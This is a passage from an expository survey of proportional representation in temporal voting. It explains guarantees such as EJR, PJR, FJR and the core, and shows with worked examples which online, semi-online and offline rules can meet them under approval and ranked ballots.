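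A negative answer for committees would also rule out an online rule for weak EJR, but ruling out an online rule would not settle the question for committees. A committee rule sees all the ballots before it fills the first seat, while an adversary can keep changing the ballots and alternatives that an online rule faces. Chandak and colleagues therefore suggest that impossibility may be easier to prove for online rules. Hazon and colleagues have already proved that knowing the horizon helps when voters rank the alternatives. If weak JR must hold however many of the voters' top choices count as approved, a semi-online rule can always satisfy it, but no online rule can.

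## Group guarantees that require all preferences in advance

Knowing the horizon is enough to satisfy weak EJR, but *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* proves that no semi-online rule satisfies full EJR. Offline rules can satisfy it, and some meet stronger guarantees.

### Why no semi-online rule satisfies EJR

The smallest case of the proof has eight voters and eight rounds. In each of the first four rounds, every voter approves one alternative that nobody else approves, so only one voter approves the winner.

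Suppose four different voters win these rounds, and call them voters 1 to 4. The adversary then chooses the following ballots for the second half:

| | Wins in rounds 1 to 4 | Ballots in rounds 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 to 4 | one each | all approve h |
| Voters 5 to 8 | none | each approves a different alternative |

Each of voters 5 to 8 approves something in all eight rounds, which entitles her to 8 × 1/8 = 1 win. No two of them ever approve the same alternative, so they need all four remaining rounds. But voters 1 to 4 make up half of all voters and agree on h in four rounds, so EJR requires at least one of them to have 4 × 4/8 = 2 wins. The rule violates EJR whether or not h wins a round. If h does, one of voters 5 to 8 ends with no wins, and if it doesn't, voters 1 to 4 end with one win each.

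The published proof assumes "by symmetry" that four different voters win the first four rounds. Symmetry doesn't cover a rule that lets someone win twice in those rounds, but such a rule is even easier to defeat. It leaves at least five voters without a win after round 4. If all voters keep wanting different outcomes, the last four rounds can satisfy only four of them, so at least one voter never gets the win she is entitled to.

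An offline rule can handle the ballots in the table by letting voters 5 to 8 win the first four rounds and choosing h in the other four, which gives voters 1 to 4 four wins each. But after four rounds, the ballots so far don't show which voters will later agree.

PJR can still be satisfied online because it counts the wins of a group's members together. In this example, sequential Phragmén gives every voter exactly one win, so voters 1 to 4 have four wins between them, twice what PJR requires.

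In larger versions of the example, the gap between what EJR requires and what a group gets can be very wide. With 200 voters, 200 rounds and complete disagreement in the first 100 rounds, a semi-online rule that satisfies weak JR must let 100 different voters win those rounds. If these 100 voters then agree in every remaining round, EJR requires one of them to have 50 wins. But weak JR requires the rule to give every remaining round to the other 100 voters, so nobody in the group gets more than one win.

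Randomising the first half does not solve the problem either, even if the adversary must fix the ballots in advance. With eight voters, there are 70 ways to choose the four who will later agree, plus one continuation in which nobody ever agrees. Whatever happens in the first half, at least one of these 71 continuations leads to a violation. So for any randomised rule, some fixed input leads to a violation with probability at least 1/71.

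A similar conflict arises when a group hires people one at a time. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin, 2025) studies a model with a fixed number of posts, in which voters must accept or reject each applicant on arrival. Do and co-authors showed in 2022 that no online rule satisfies EJR in this setting, although some rule can approximate it well with approval ballots. With numerical ratings, no online rule can guarantee even a small fraction of it. Suppose ten voters fill ten posts, and each of the first ten applicants is worth 0.99 to a different voter and nothing to the others. A rule that guarantees 1% of what EJR requires must hire all ten, because the voter who likes an applicant may not like anyone who comes later. Ten more applicants then arrive, each worth 10 to every voter. Hiring them instead would have given every voter a utility of 100, so 1%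 of the requirement is 1, but each voter has only 0.99. This argument depends on an unfavourable order of arrival. If the order were random, as the classic secretary problem assumes, the chance that all ten popular applicants arrive last would be only 1 in 184,756.

### Proportional Approval Voting

Proportional Approval Voting, or PAV, is an offline rule that satisfies EJR. It is based on a method that Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. A voter's first win adds 1 to the score of a series, her second adds 1/2, her third 1/3, and so on. PAV chooses a series with the highest total:

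PAV score = the sum over all voters i of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/uᵢ)

Suppose six of ten friends always want pizza and four always want curry, and they plan ten dinners. PAV chooses six pizza dinners and four curry dinners. Replacing a curry dinner with pizza would add 6 × 1/7 to the PAV score and subtract 4 × 1/4, a net loss. Replacing a pizza dinner with curry would add 4 × 1/5 and subtract 6 × 1/6, also a net loss.

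PAV compares complete series, so it can account for the wins that voters will get later, whereas the online rule Perpetual PAV applies the same fractions one round at a time.

Chandak and colleagues prove that PAV satisfies EJR by showing that if an outcome violates EJR, its PAV score can be increased. Suppose a group of s voters agrees in k rounds and has an entitlement of ℓ ≥ 1, but every member has at most ℓ − 1 wins. For each of the k rounds, they consider replacing only that round's winner with the group's common alternative.

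1. A member who did not approve the old winner gains a win. This adds at least 1/ℓ to the score, because she had at most ℓ − 1 wins before.
2. Each member lost at least k − (ℓ − 1) of these rounds. Over all k replacements, the members' gains therefore add up to at least s(k − ℓ + 1)/ℓ.
3. An outsider with u wins can lose 1/u in a replacement, but only in a round that she had won. There are at most u such rounds, so her losses add up to at most 1.
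4. There are n − s outsiders, so the k replacements together change the score by at least s(k − ℓ + 1)/ℓ − (n − s) = sk/ℓ + s/ℓ − n.
5. The entitlement means that s ≥ ℓn/k, so sk/ℓ is at least n and s/ℓ is at least n/k. The total change is therefore at least n/k, and at least one replacement raises the score by n/k² or more.

A series with the highest score allows no such replacement, so it satisfies EJR. It is also Pareto optimal.

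In step 3, the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on ensure that an outsider's total loss is at most 1, however many wins she has. If the score counted wins equally, an outsider could lose as much as her total number of wins, and a majority that won every round could outweigh any minority's claim.

### Finding an EJR series in polynomial time

Finding a series with the highest PAV score is NP-hard even when ballots never change. However, the proof needs only a series that no single replacement improves by much. Chandak and colleagues therefore also study a local search, which starts with any series and changes one round at a time. It makes a change only if the PAV score rises by at least n/T², and stops when no such change remains. Since k is at most T, step 5 guarantees that any series that violates EJR allows such a change, so the search can stop only at a series that satisfies EJR.

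The score never exceeds n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T), so the search makes at most

T² · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)

changes. This is about 52,000 for 100 rounds, regardless of the number of voters. Finding each change requires only a check of every alternative in every round.

Suppose the search starts from the online result for the eight voters above, where each voter has one win and the score is 8. Choosing h in round 5 gives voters 1 to 4 a second win and takes away voter 5's only win, so the score rises by 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1. Giving round 1 to voter 5 instead of voter 1 then adds 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The search can reach the offline solution in eight changes, raising the score to about 12.3.

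The result satisfies EJR but may not be Pareto optimal, and local search has no direct way to add further conditions. *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* also describes an integer linear program, a standard form for optimisation problems with whole-number variables. A group can use it to set a minimum number of wins for each voter and then find the series with the highest total utility among those that satisfy EJR and meet the minimums. The method runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of voters, but its running time can grow extremely fast as that number increases.

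### The Greedy Cohesive Rule

The Greedy Cohesive Rule satisfies EJR by reserving rounds for groups directly. The version in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting* works in two stages:

1. Choose the group with the largest entitlement, discard every group that shares a member with it, and repeat until no groups are left.
2. Go through the chosen groups in order of how many rounds they agree in, starting with the fewest. Let each group decide as many of those rounds as its entitlement, and choose an alternative that all its members approve.

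With the eight voters above, the first stage chooses voters 1 to 4 together and then voters 5 to 8 individually. Voters 1 to 4 agree only in the last four rounds, so the second stage reserves two of those rounds for h. The other four voters each approve something in every round, so each can take any of the remaining six rounds.

The rule always has enough rounds left to give each chosen group its entitlement. When it reaches a group that agrees in k rounds, every earlier group agrees in at most k rounds. The chosen groups don't overlap, so their shares of the voters add up to at most 1. Their entitlements, including the current group's, therefore add up to at most k.

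Every member of a chosen group gets at least the group's entitlement. Each discarded group shares a member with a chosen group whose entitlement was at least as large, so EJR holds for it too. But the rule may have to consider every possible set of voters, which takes exponential time.

### EJR+

Under EJR, a single dissenting member is enough to remove a round from a group's count of agreement. In the following example, six voters decide three rounds:

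| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | a | a |
| Voter 2 | a | a | d |
| Voter 3 | a | c | a |
| Voters 4 to 6 | b | b | b |

EJR permits b to win every round, even though half of the voters then never win. Voters 1 to 3 agree only once, which gives them a claim to 3/6 of a win. Voters 1 and 2 agree twice, as do voters 1 and 3, but each pair has a claim to only 4/6 of a win. All these claims round down to zero.

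Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, propose a guarantee called EJR+ that counts partial agreement. Suppose that in each of τ rounds, at least σ members of a group approve the same alternative. These can be different members in different rounds. If all members of the group also have a common alternative in at least one round, EJR+ requires one of two things:

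- some member has at least στ/n wins, rounded down; or
- the winner of every round in which they all have a common alternative is one that they all approve.

In the example, at least two of voters 1 to 3 agree in each of the three rounds, so their claim is 2 × 3/6 = 1 win. If b wins all three rounds, none of them has a win, even though they all approve a in round 1. EJR+ therefore rules out this outcome.

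Phillips and colleagues show that local search for PAV satisfies EJR+ if it also accepts somewhat smaller improvements, so a group can compute a series of decisions with this guarantee in polynomial time. EJR+ is stronger than EJR but easier to check. Adding a voter to a group can end its unanimous agreement, but it cannot reduce the number of members who approve the same alternative. To find a violation, one can therefore check, for each losing alternative and each possible number of wins, all the voters who approve that alternative and have fewer wins than that number, instead of searching through all possible groups.

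### Full justified representation

EJR+ still requires a round in which the whole group agrees. A group may never have one and still be able to make all its members better off by satisfying them at different times. Three voters face such a case here:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | b |
| Voter 2 | b | a | b |
| Voter 3 | b | b | a |

If a wins every round, each voter has one win, and both EJR and EJR+ hold. But choosing b in every round would give each voter two wins.

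Phillips and colleagues rule this out with full justified representation (FJR), a guarantee adapted from committee elections. A group of s voters names q rounds and may claim qs/n of them, rounded down. An adversary decides which ones. The group then chooses the winners of those rounds to make its worst-off member as well off as possible. FJR requires that at least one member have at least as many wins in the actual series as the worst-off member would have under this plan.

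FJR implies EJR because a group can name exactly the rounds in which it agrees and, whichever of these it gets, choose winners that all its members approve. In the example with three voters, the whole group can claim all three rounds and give everyone two wins, so choosing a in all three rounds violates FJR. Because the adversary chooses which of the named rounds a group gets, the group cannot claim only its most favourable ones.

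Phillips and colleagues use a variant of the Greedy Cohesive Rule to show that a series satisfying FJR always exists, but their method takes exponential time. Ordinary local search for PAV can miss such a series. When a wins every round in the example, changing any one round to b adds 2 × 1/2 to the score and subtracts 1, so the score stays the same and the search stops.

*Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) solves this problem by subtracting a very small multiple of the worst-off voter's utility from the PAV score. This lets the search leave the tie, although it seems perverse to reward making the worst-off voter even worse off. Changing round 1 to b reduces voter 1 from one win to none, which slightly raises the modified score. Changing the other two rounds then increases the PAV score by 5/6 and 2/3, and everyone ends with two wins.

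This search runs in polynomial time and satisfies a stronger guarantee, FJR+, which implies both FJR and EJR+. FJR+ uses the largest number of group members who approve the same alternative in each round, summed over all rounds. If the sum is greater than nβ for a whole number β, FJR+ requires some member to have at least β wins. Two further conditions cover certain cases in which the sum is exactly nβ.

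Dividing the sum by n gives the group's share of the voters multiplied by the highest average number of wins its members could have. Suppose six of ten voters form a group, and the largest numbers of members who agree in each of four rounds are 4, 3, 3 and 2. The members could have at most 12 wins in total, or two each on average. Multiplying this average by the group's share, six tenths, gives 1.2, so at least one member must have a win.

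Teh's method for checking FJR+ is also fast, because for each β it needs to check only one group, made up of all voters with fewer than β wins. But the proven limit on the search is high, at about 2.3 million changes for ten voters and ten rounds. A slightly stronger guarantee, which also covers every group whose sum is exactly nβ, can always be met, but nobody knows whether a polynomial-time rule can do so.

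An online rule can sometimes meet a guarantee for groups that only partly agree if the guarantee counts members' wins together, as PJR does. Phillips and colleagues show that serial dictatorship does this when the number of rounds T is a multiple of n and nobody submits an empty ballot. Any s voters then decide sT/n rounds between them, so the group wins at least that many rounds. A plan limited to sT/n rounds could not give the group's worst-off member more wins than that, even if the group chose the rounds.

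### The core

FJR requires only that one member do as well as the worst-off member would under the group's plan. The core, a concept from cooperative game theory, instead compares each member's utility with what that same member would get under the plan. A series is in the core if no group can use its share of the rounds to make all its members better off. As with FJR, the group names a set of rounds and an adversary decides which of those rounds the group gets. Every series in the core satisfies FJR, because if a series violated FJR, every member of some group would have fewer wins than the worst-off member would have under the group's plan, and the plan would make them all better off.

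In 2025, Phillips and colleagues left open whether the core always contains a series. If groups could choose their rounds, some inputs would have no series in the core. Teh cites *Existence of the core in approval-based committee elections*, a 2026 paper by Becker, Greger and Peters on the same question for committees. Results for committees do not automatically apply to a series of decisions, because a committee can include several candidates that would compete in the same round. For example, suppose two voters disagree in round 1 and approve nothing in round 2. A committee of two could include both favourites from round 1, but a series can include only one.

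### Limits for offline rules

PJR rounds every entitlement down, so a group with a claim to 0.9 wins may get nothing. A stronger version would round up any claim within some small ε of the next whole number. Chandak and colleagues prove that for every positive ε, there are inputs on which no series satisfies this version.

In a simple example, ten voters want ten different outcomes in each of nine rounds. Each voter has a claim to 9 × 1/10 = 0.9 wins. With ε = 0.1, all ten would be entitled to a win, but only nine of them can get one in nine rounds. For a smaller ε, the same argument works with n voters and n − 1 rounds if n is at least 1/ε.

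Chandak and colleagues use larger groups to prove that extra rounds may not help. In each of the first k rounds, every set of s voters has an alternative that only its members approve, where s is slightly less than n/k. In all later rounds, each voter approves a different alternative. The first k winners please at most ks voters, and each later winner pleases only one. If k and n are large enough, at least s voters never approve a winner, even though they all approved a common alternative in each of the first k rounds.

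The same construction applies to the more generous version of PJR discussed earlier, in which a group whose size entitles it to ℓ of the T rounds needs to agree in only ℓ of them. Without all preferences in advance, this version remains impossible to guarantee even if a group must agree in ten times as many rounds, or if it gets only a tenth of the wins, rounded down. The same holds for any constant factor in place of ten.

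The generous version can be impossible to satisfy even when each voter approves exactly one alternative per round. Phillips and colleagues give an example with twelve voters and six rounds. In round 1, the voters form three groups of four, each with its own favourite. In the other five rounds, everyone wants something different. Any two voters from the same group agree once and make up a sixth of all voters, so the generous version entitles them to a win. At most 4 + 5 = 9 voters can get a win over the six rounds, so at least three get none. These voters all come from the two groups that lost round 1, so at least two of them belong to the same group.

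Chandak and colleagues report that with yes-or-no decisions, PAV, the Method of Equal Shares and Sequential Phragmén all satisfy the generous version of the guarantee, and credit the result to Freeman and co-authors (2020). These decisions are easier because when a group disagrees about a yes-or-no question, either answer pleases at least one of its members.

An offline rule can also satisfy the version of PJR that rounds up only when some series meets the rounded-up guarantee. It can do so by checking every possible series, though this may be very slow. Chandak and colleagues prove that no semi-online rule can satisfy this version. Ten voters and nine rounds are again enough to show this for ε = 0.1. In the first eight rounds, every voter wants something different, so at least two voters have no win before the last round. In round 9, the adversary gives two such voters different favourites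 and has the other eight agree on c. Whichever alternative wins, at least one of the two ends with no win. If the rule had let each of those two voters win one of the first eight rounds and then chosen c, all ten would have had a win.

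## Group guarantees when voters rank the alternatives

The group guarantees above depend on which alternatives each voter approves, and a ranking does not show this. A voter who ranks curry first, pizza second and steak third may approve only curry, or pizza as well. Hazon and colleagues therefore ask whether a single series of decisions can be fair to every group no matter how far down the ranking each voter's approval extends, and how much information about the future a rule needs to find such a series. Their motivating example is choosing one of several language-model responses to each prompt, based on rankings by annotators who may agree about one prompt and disagree about the next.

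### Cutoffs and solid coalitions

A cutoff of r turns a ranking into an approval ballot for the voter's top r alternatives. Brill and Peters (2023), in *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting*, required committees to be fair at every cutoff, with the same cutoff for all voters. A series of decisions allows three versions of this idea:

- **Fixed cutoff:** all voters have the same cutoff in all rounds.
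- **Round cutoffs:** all voters have the same cutoff within a round, but it may change between rounds.
- **Individual cutoffs:** each voter has her own cutoff in each round.

A series satisfies JR with round cutoffs, for example, if it satisfies JR for every choice of round cutoffs. A fixed cutoff is a special case of round cutoffs, which are a special case of individual cutoffs, so guarantees become harder to meet as the cutoffs become more flexible.

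In 1984 the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed an approach that does not need cutoffs. It protects solid coalitions, which are groups whose members all rank the same set of alternatives above everything else, possibly in different orders. For example, three friends who all rank the town's two Indian restaurants above all others form a solid coalition even if they disagree about which is better. Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) entitles such a group to winners from its top set in proportion to its size and the number of rounds in which it is solid. The set has the same size in every round in the fixed-cutoff version of PSC, while its size may change between rounds in the version with round cutoffs.

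PSC is weaker than PJR because it protects only groups whose members all rank the same set of alternatives on top, and a group can agree on an alternative without doing that. In an example from Brill and Peters, four voters elect a committee of two. Voters 1 and 2 have different favourites but rank the same candidate second. They are half of the electorate, but PSC permits a committee whose highest-ranked member is fourth on both their ballots.

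The table shows the least information a rule needs to satisfy each guarantee on every input. Weak guarantees again cover only groups that agree or are solid in every round.

| Guarantee | Fixed cutoff | Round cutoffs | Individual cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak PSC | online | online | not defined |
| Weak JR, weak PJR | semi-online | semi-online | not always attainable |
| PSC | offline | not always attainable | not defined |
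| JR, PJR | offline | not always attainable | not always attainable |
| Weak EJR, EJR | not always attainable | not always attainable | not always attainable |

### Why every version of EJR fails

With approval ballots, an offline rule can always satisfy EJR. With rankings, two voters and three alternatives are enough to make even weak EJR with a fixed cutoff impossible. Hazon and colleagues adapt the proof from an example by Brill and Peters. In every round, the voters have these rankings:

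| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | c | b | a |

Suppose there are at least two rounds. With a cutoff of 1, each voter alone is entitled to half of the rounds, rounded down, so a and c must each win at least once. With a cutoff of 2, both voters approve b in every round. Together they are entitled to all T rounds, so EJR requires one of them to approve every winner. This is impossible if a and c both win, because voter 1 does not approve c and voter 2 does not approve a.

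PJR avoids this problem. Over two rounds, the series a, c satisfies PJR at both cutoffs, because with a cutoff of 2 each winner pleases one of the voters.

With only two alternatives, voters who agree at a common cutoff approve exactly the same alternatives. Weak EJR is then equivalent to weak PJR for fixed and round cutoffs, and an online rule can satisfy both. With individual cutoffs, weak EJR can be impossible to satisfy even when there are only two alternatives.

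### Why fixed-cutoff JR needs future preferences

Hazon and colleagues adapt the Greedy Cohesive Rule to satisfy PJR with a fixed cutoff. Their offline rule processes the cutoffs in increasing order. At each one, it reserves rounds only for the part of a group's entitlement that reservations at smaller cutoffs have not covered. The earlier reservations still count because a voter who approves a winner at one cutoff also approves it at every larger one. The rule takes exponential time, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time rule exists.

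No semi-online rule can guarantee even JR with a fixed cutoff. The proof uses eight rounds and sixteen voters, divided into eight pairs. Each pair has two alternatives of its own. In the first four rounds, both members rank these two above everything else, but in opposite orders. The adversary then looks at the first four winners:

| | Rankings in rounds 1 to 4 | Rankings in rounds 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
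| Pairs with at least one winner among their alternatives | own two on top, in opposite orders | all use the same ranking, with the winner of round 1 first |
| Pairs without a winner | own two on top, in opposite orders | unchanged |

1. Four rounds can produce winners for at most four pairs, so at least four pairs have none.
2. With a cutoff of 2, each pair without a winner agrees in all eight rounds, which entitles it to 8 × 2/16 = 1 win. Its members approve only their own two alternatives, so each such pair needs a separate round.
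3. Only four rounds remain. The rule can succeed only if exactly four pairs are still without a winner and it gives each of them one round.
4. In that case, the first four winners came from four different pairs. Each was the favourite of one member of its pair and the second choice of the other. Consider the four members whose favourites did not win.
5. With a cutoff of 1, these four voters all approve the winner of round 1 in each of the last four rounds. This entitles them to 4 × 4/16 = 1 win.
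6. None of their favourites won in the first half, and the other pairs need every round in the second half. The four voters end with no wins, which violates JR.

The difficulty comes from requiring JR at both cutoffs. If the cutoff were known, Sequential Phragmén would satisfy even PJR online. An offline rule can satisfy JR at every cutoff in this example by first serving the four pairs whose rankings don't change, then choosing the favourite of the other eight voters four times. The same proof shows that no semi-online rule can satisfy PSC with a fixed cutoff, because every group used in the proof is a solid coalition.

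Round cutoffs can make JR impossible even offline. Suppose twelve friends share five dinners and choose from four Italian, four Indian and four Thai restaurants. Each friend has a different favourite and always ranks it first, followed by the other three restaurants of the same cuisine. At least one cuisine, say Thai, wins at most one dinner, so at least three friends have Thai favourites that never win. Suppose the cutoff is 4 when another cuisine wins and 1 when a Thai restaurant wins. Three of these friends then agree in at least four rounds, which entitles them to 4 × 3/12 = 1 win, but they never approve the winner.

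This standard is demanding because the friends count all four Thai restaurants as acceptable when the group goes elsewhere, but only their favourites when it goes to a Thai restaurant.

### Why weak JR and weak PJR need the horizon

When groups have to agree in every round, PJR with round cutoffs can be satisfied if the horizon T is known. Hazon and colleagues use a version of the Method of Equal Shares in which each of the n voters has a budget of T/n and each round costs 1. The rule raises the cutoff from 1 until some alternative's supporters can afford it, then picks a winner and collects payments as usual. It never stops early, because at the highest cutoff every voter approves everything.

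The members of a group entitled to ℓ wins start with at least ℓ units in total. While they have had fewer than ℓ wins and have paid only for those, they have at least one unit left, which is enough to buy their common alternative at that round's cutoff. The rule therefore finds a winner at that cutoff or a lower one, and any member who pays for it also approves it at the group's cutoff. So if the group ended with fewer than ℓ wins, its members would have paid only for those wins and would have money left, which is impossible because the rule always spends everyone's entire budget.

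The horizon can change which alternatives should win even if the rankings never change. Suppose four voters each have a different favourite but all rank x second:

| | Horizon of 2 rounds | Horizon of 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per voter | 1/2 | 1 |
| Lowest cutoff with an affordable alternative | 2 | 1 |
| Winners | x both times | each voter's favourite once |

No online rule can satisfy weak JR for both a two-round and a four-round horizon. With two rounds, at least two voters do not get their favourites. At a cutoff of 2, these two voters agree on x in both rounds and are entitled to 2 × 2/4 = 1 win, so x must win at least once. With four rounds and a cutoff of 1, each voter is entitled to one win, so each of the four favourites wins one round and x never wins. But an online rule must choose the same first two winners in both cases.

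Aziz and colleagues used a similar example for committees, where it shows that committee monotonicity is incompatible with JR at every cutoff.

### Why weak PSC needs no knowledge of the future

PSC never requires x to win in that example. Any set of alternatives that two of the voters both rank above all others contains their favourites as well as x, so a win for either favourite also satisfies PSC for those two voters.

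Hazon and colleagues prove that an online rule can always satisfy weak PSC, with either a fixed cutoff or round cutoffs. They adapt the Solid Coalition Refinement rule, which Aziz and colleagues designed for committees. Each group that has been solid in every round so far has a priority:

priority = number of members / (number of wins so far + 1)

The rule selects the coalition with the highest priority and keeps only the alternatives in its top set. It then selects the highest-priority coalition with a smaller top set within that set, and repeats this step until one alternative remains.

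Suppose seven friends choose among three restaurants, Roma, Napoli and Delhi. Three of them rank Roma first and Napoli second, two rank Napoli first and Roma second, and the other two rank Delhi first. The relevant priorities are:

| Round | Roma or Napoli (5 voters) | Roma (3 voters) | Napoli (2 voters) | Delhi (2 voters) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Roma |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | Napoli |
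| 3 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | Delhi |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Roma |

In round 2, the five friends who like Italian food have the highest priority as a group, so only Roma and Napoli remain. Napoli then wins because its supporters have had fewer wins relative to their number.

The proof uses imaginary payments that are not part of the rule. Each voter starts with one unit of money, and each winner costs n/T. The voters can divide the costs so that any coalition with a priority of at least n/T has paid only for its own wins. When such a coalition determines the winner, its members therefore have enough money left to pay. After T rounds, nobody has any money left. A coalition that was still owed a win would have a priority of at least n/T and some unspent money, which is a contradiction. The rule's choices do not depend on T, so the argument works for every horizon.

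The rule runs in polynomial time with a fixed cutoff, but it may have to consider exponentially many combinations with round cutoffs. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time online rule exists for round cutoffs, although the Method of Equal Shares provides a polynomial-time semi-online rule.

### What individual cutoffs require

Under individual cutoffs, a group that agrees in every round is sure of a win only when no alternative is better than the winner for all its members. If all members prefer the same alternative to the winner, each can set her cutoff at that alternative, so that they all approve it and none approves the winner. If there is no such alternative, then whenever they all approve an alternative, at least one member likes the winner at least as much as that alternative and so approves the winner too.

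Weak PJR with individual cutoffs can therefore be stated without cutoffs. If a group makes up a quarter of the voters, then in at least a quarter of the rounds, rounded down, there must be no alternative that all its members prefer to the winner. Weak JR becomes a version of local stability, which Aziz, Elkind and colleagues defined for committees in *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (2017). A committee is locally stable if no sufficiently large group prefers the same outsider to every member of the committee.

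Even weak JR is sometimes impossible in this version. Suppose four voters have the following rankings in both of two rounds:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c | d |
| Voter 2 | b | c | d | a |
| Voter 3 | c | d | a | b |
| Voter 4 | d | a | b | c |

At least two voters never get their favourites. If a and b win, voters 3 and 4 both prefer d to either winner. They make up half of the group and are entitled to one win, but with suitable cutoffs they get none. The same argument works for any other pair of winners.

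### The smallest possible loss

Serial dictatorship, in which voters take turns choosing their favourites, comes as close to PJR with individual cutoffs as any rule can. A voter approves her favourite at every cutoff, so each of her turns is a win for every group she belongs to. A group can fall short of its guarantee only because the last cycle is incomplete.

Write T = qn + s, where q is the number of complete cycles and s is the number of extra turns. Hazon and colleagues prove that no group ever falls short of its entitlement by more than

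s(n − s)/n, rounded down

The worst case is the group of n − s voters who did not get an extra turn. With ten voters and 15 rounds, five voters get only one turn each. If they agree in every round, they are entitled to 15 × 5/10 = 7.5 wins, rounded down to 7, but they may win only five.

The loss never exceeds a quarter of the number of voters, however long the series is. Borodin and Lueger had already found that serial dictatorship has a bounded loss for approval ballots.

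No rule can guarantee a smaller loss, even offline and only for groups that agree in every round. The proof extends the four-voter example to n voters, each of whose rankings starts at a different point on the same circle of alternatives:

1. For any series, take the n − s voters whose favourites win least often. Together, their favourites win at most q(n − s) times. Otherwise at least one of them would have won q + 1 times or more, as would each of the other s favourites, and there would be more than T winners.
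2. Suppose the winner of a round is not the favourite of anyone in this group. Go backwards around the circle from the winner to the first alternative that is a member's favourite. Every member prefers that alternative to the winner.
3. With suitable individual cutoffs, the group therefore agrees in every round but wins only when a member's favourite wins. It gets at most q(n − s) wins and falls short by the amount in the formula.

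Serial dictatorship satisfies PJR if and only if T differs from a multiple of n by at most one. For any other T, the circular rankings make exact PJR impossible. JR, by contrast, is always attainable once T is at least n − 1.

### Few favourites

These impossible cases arise only when voters have many different favourites in the same round. If voters have at most three different favourites between them in each round, a semi-online rule satisfies PJR exactly, even with individual cutoffs. This covers any group that always chooses among three alternatives, however many voters it has.

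The rule gives each voter a budget of T/n. In each round, it picks the favourite whose supporters have the most money left in total, and collects one unit from them, or everything they have if that is less. While the voters together have at least three units, the richest set of supporters can pay a full unit. With two rounds to go, at most two units remain. Each of the last two rounds collects at least a third of what is left, so at most 2 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/9 of a unit remains at the end. A group of voters pays at most one unit each time a member's favourite wins. Since the group has less than one unit left at the end, it must have received its full entitlement.

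When there are two different favourites per round, an online rule achieves the same and also satisfies PJR within every block of consecutive rounds. It is an open question whether an online rule can satisfy exact PJR, counting from the first round, when there are three.

When voters have four different favourites, weak PJR with individual cutoffs can be impossible for any horizon of two or more rounds. With four favourites and at least seven rounds, GreedyJR always achieves JR online if it counts only favourites as approved.

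### Alternatives or voters in a line

Two other restrictions allow any number of favourites. Rankings are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged in a line so that each voter likes them less the further they are from her favourite in either direction. Preferences over room temperature are often single-peaked. Rankings are single-crossing if the voters can be arranged in a line so that, for any two alternatives, everyone who prefers the first is at one end and everyone who prefers the second is at the other.

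For either restriction, Hazon and colleagues give a semi-online rule that satisfies weak PJR exactly with individual cutoffs. The rule needs to know the order in each round, but this order may change between rounds. Each voter starts with a budget of T + 1, and the rule collects n units in each round. It goes through the voters in order, taking everything each one has left until it has enough, and selects the favourite alternative of the last voter it took from.

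With five voters and one round, each voter has two units. Voters 1 and 2 each spend both their units and voter 3 spends one, so the median voter's favourite wins. With two rounds, the favourites of voters 2 and 4 win instead.

If all members of a group prefer some other alternative to the winner, then either they all come after the last voter to pay and pay nothing, or they all come before her and have just spent everything they had. A group can therefore lose money in this way only once, and Hazon and colleagues show that the rest of its money is enough to secure what it is entitled to.

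These restrictions do not help groups that agree in only some rounds. The twelve friends could live along one street, each next to her favourite restaurant, and rank restaurants by distance. Their rankings would then be both single-peaked and single-crossing, but JR with round cutoffs would still be impossible.

An online rule must also still be given the horizon in advance. Suppose fifteen voters live along a street, each next to a different restaurant, and rank the restaurants by distance in every round. Weak JR with individual cutoffs allows at most four restaurants in a row without a win after three rounds, three after four rounds, and two after five. Three winners leave at least twelve restaurants without a win, in at most four stretches. Round 4 can break up only one stretch and round 5 only one more, so to meet all three limits the stretches could contain at most 4 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11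 restaurants, but there are at least twelve. Every online rule that isn't given the horizon therefore fails at one of these three horizons. If the rule makes random choices, then for at least one of the three it fails with probability at least one third.

If the rankings are single-crossing with the same known order of voters in every round, an online rule can limit the loss for weak PJR with individual cutoffs to 2⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. For 1,000 voters, the limit is 20 rounds, whereas serial dictatorship can lose up to 250 on unrestricted rankings. No deterministic online rule can make the loss grow more slowly than log n.

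## How much welfare is lost to online decisions and to fairness requirements

An online rule can reduce a group's welfare by choosing badly, because it doesn't know later preferences. This loss is the difference in welfare between the series it chooses and the best offline series. A fairness requirement can also reduce welfare, even when all preferences are known, by excluding the best series. That loss is the difference in welfare between the best offline series and the best one that meets the requirement.

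The usual measure of the first loss is the competitive ratio. For a measure of welfare W, it is

competitive ratio = the maximum over all inputs of W(best offline series) / W(series chosen online)

A rule with a ratio of 1 always achieves the most welfare possible in hindsight, and a rule with a ratio of 2 always achieves at least half that much.

### Total utility and the worst-off voter

For total utility, choosing the most approved alternative in every round achieves a ratio of 1, because each winner adds its number of approvals to the total, whatever happens in other rounds. The utility of the worst-off voter doesn't divide up by round, because later rounds determine who the worst-off voter is. The product of utilities doesn't either, because a win raises the product more if the voter has few other wins.

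In the earlier example with three voters and two rounds, the adversary can force both the minimum and the product to 0 online, although each could have been 1 in hindsight, so no deterministic online rule has a finite competitive ratio for either. Online rules can do better when every round has two alternatives and no ballot is empty. With 1,000 voters, online leximin then raises the lowest total at least once every ten rounds, so the worst-off voter wins at least 10 of 100 rounds, and no series could give her more than 100 wins.

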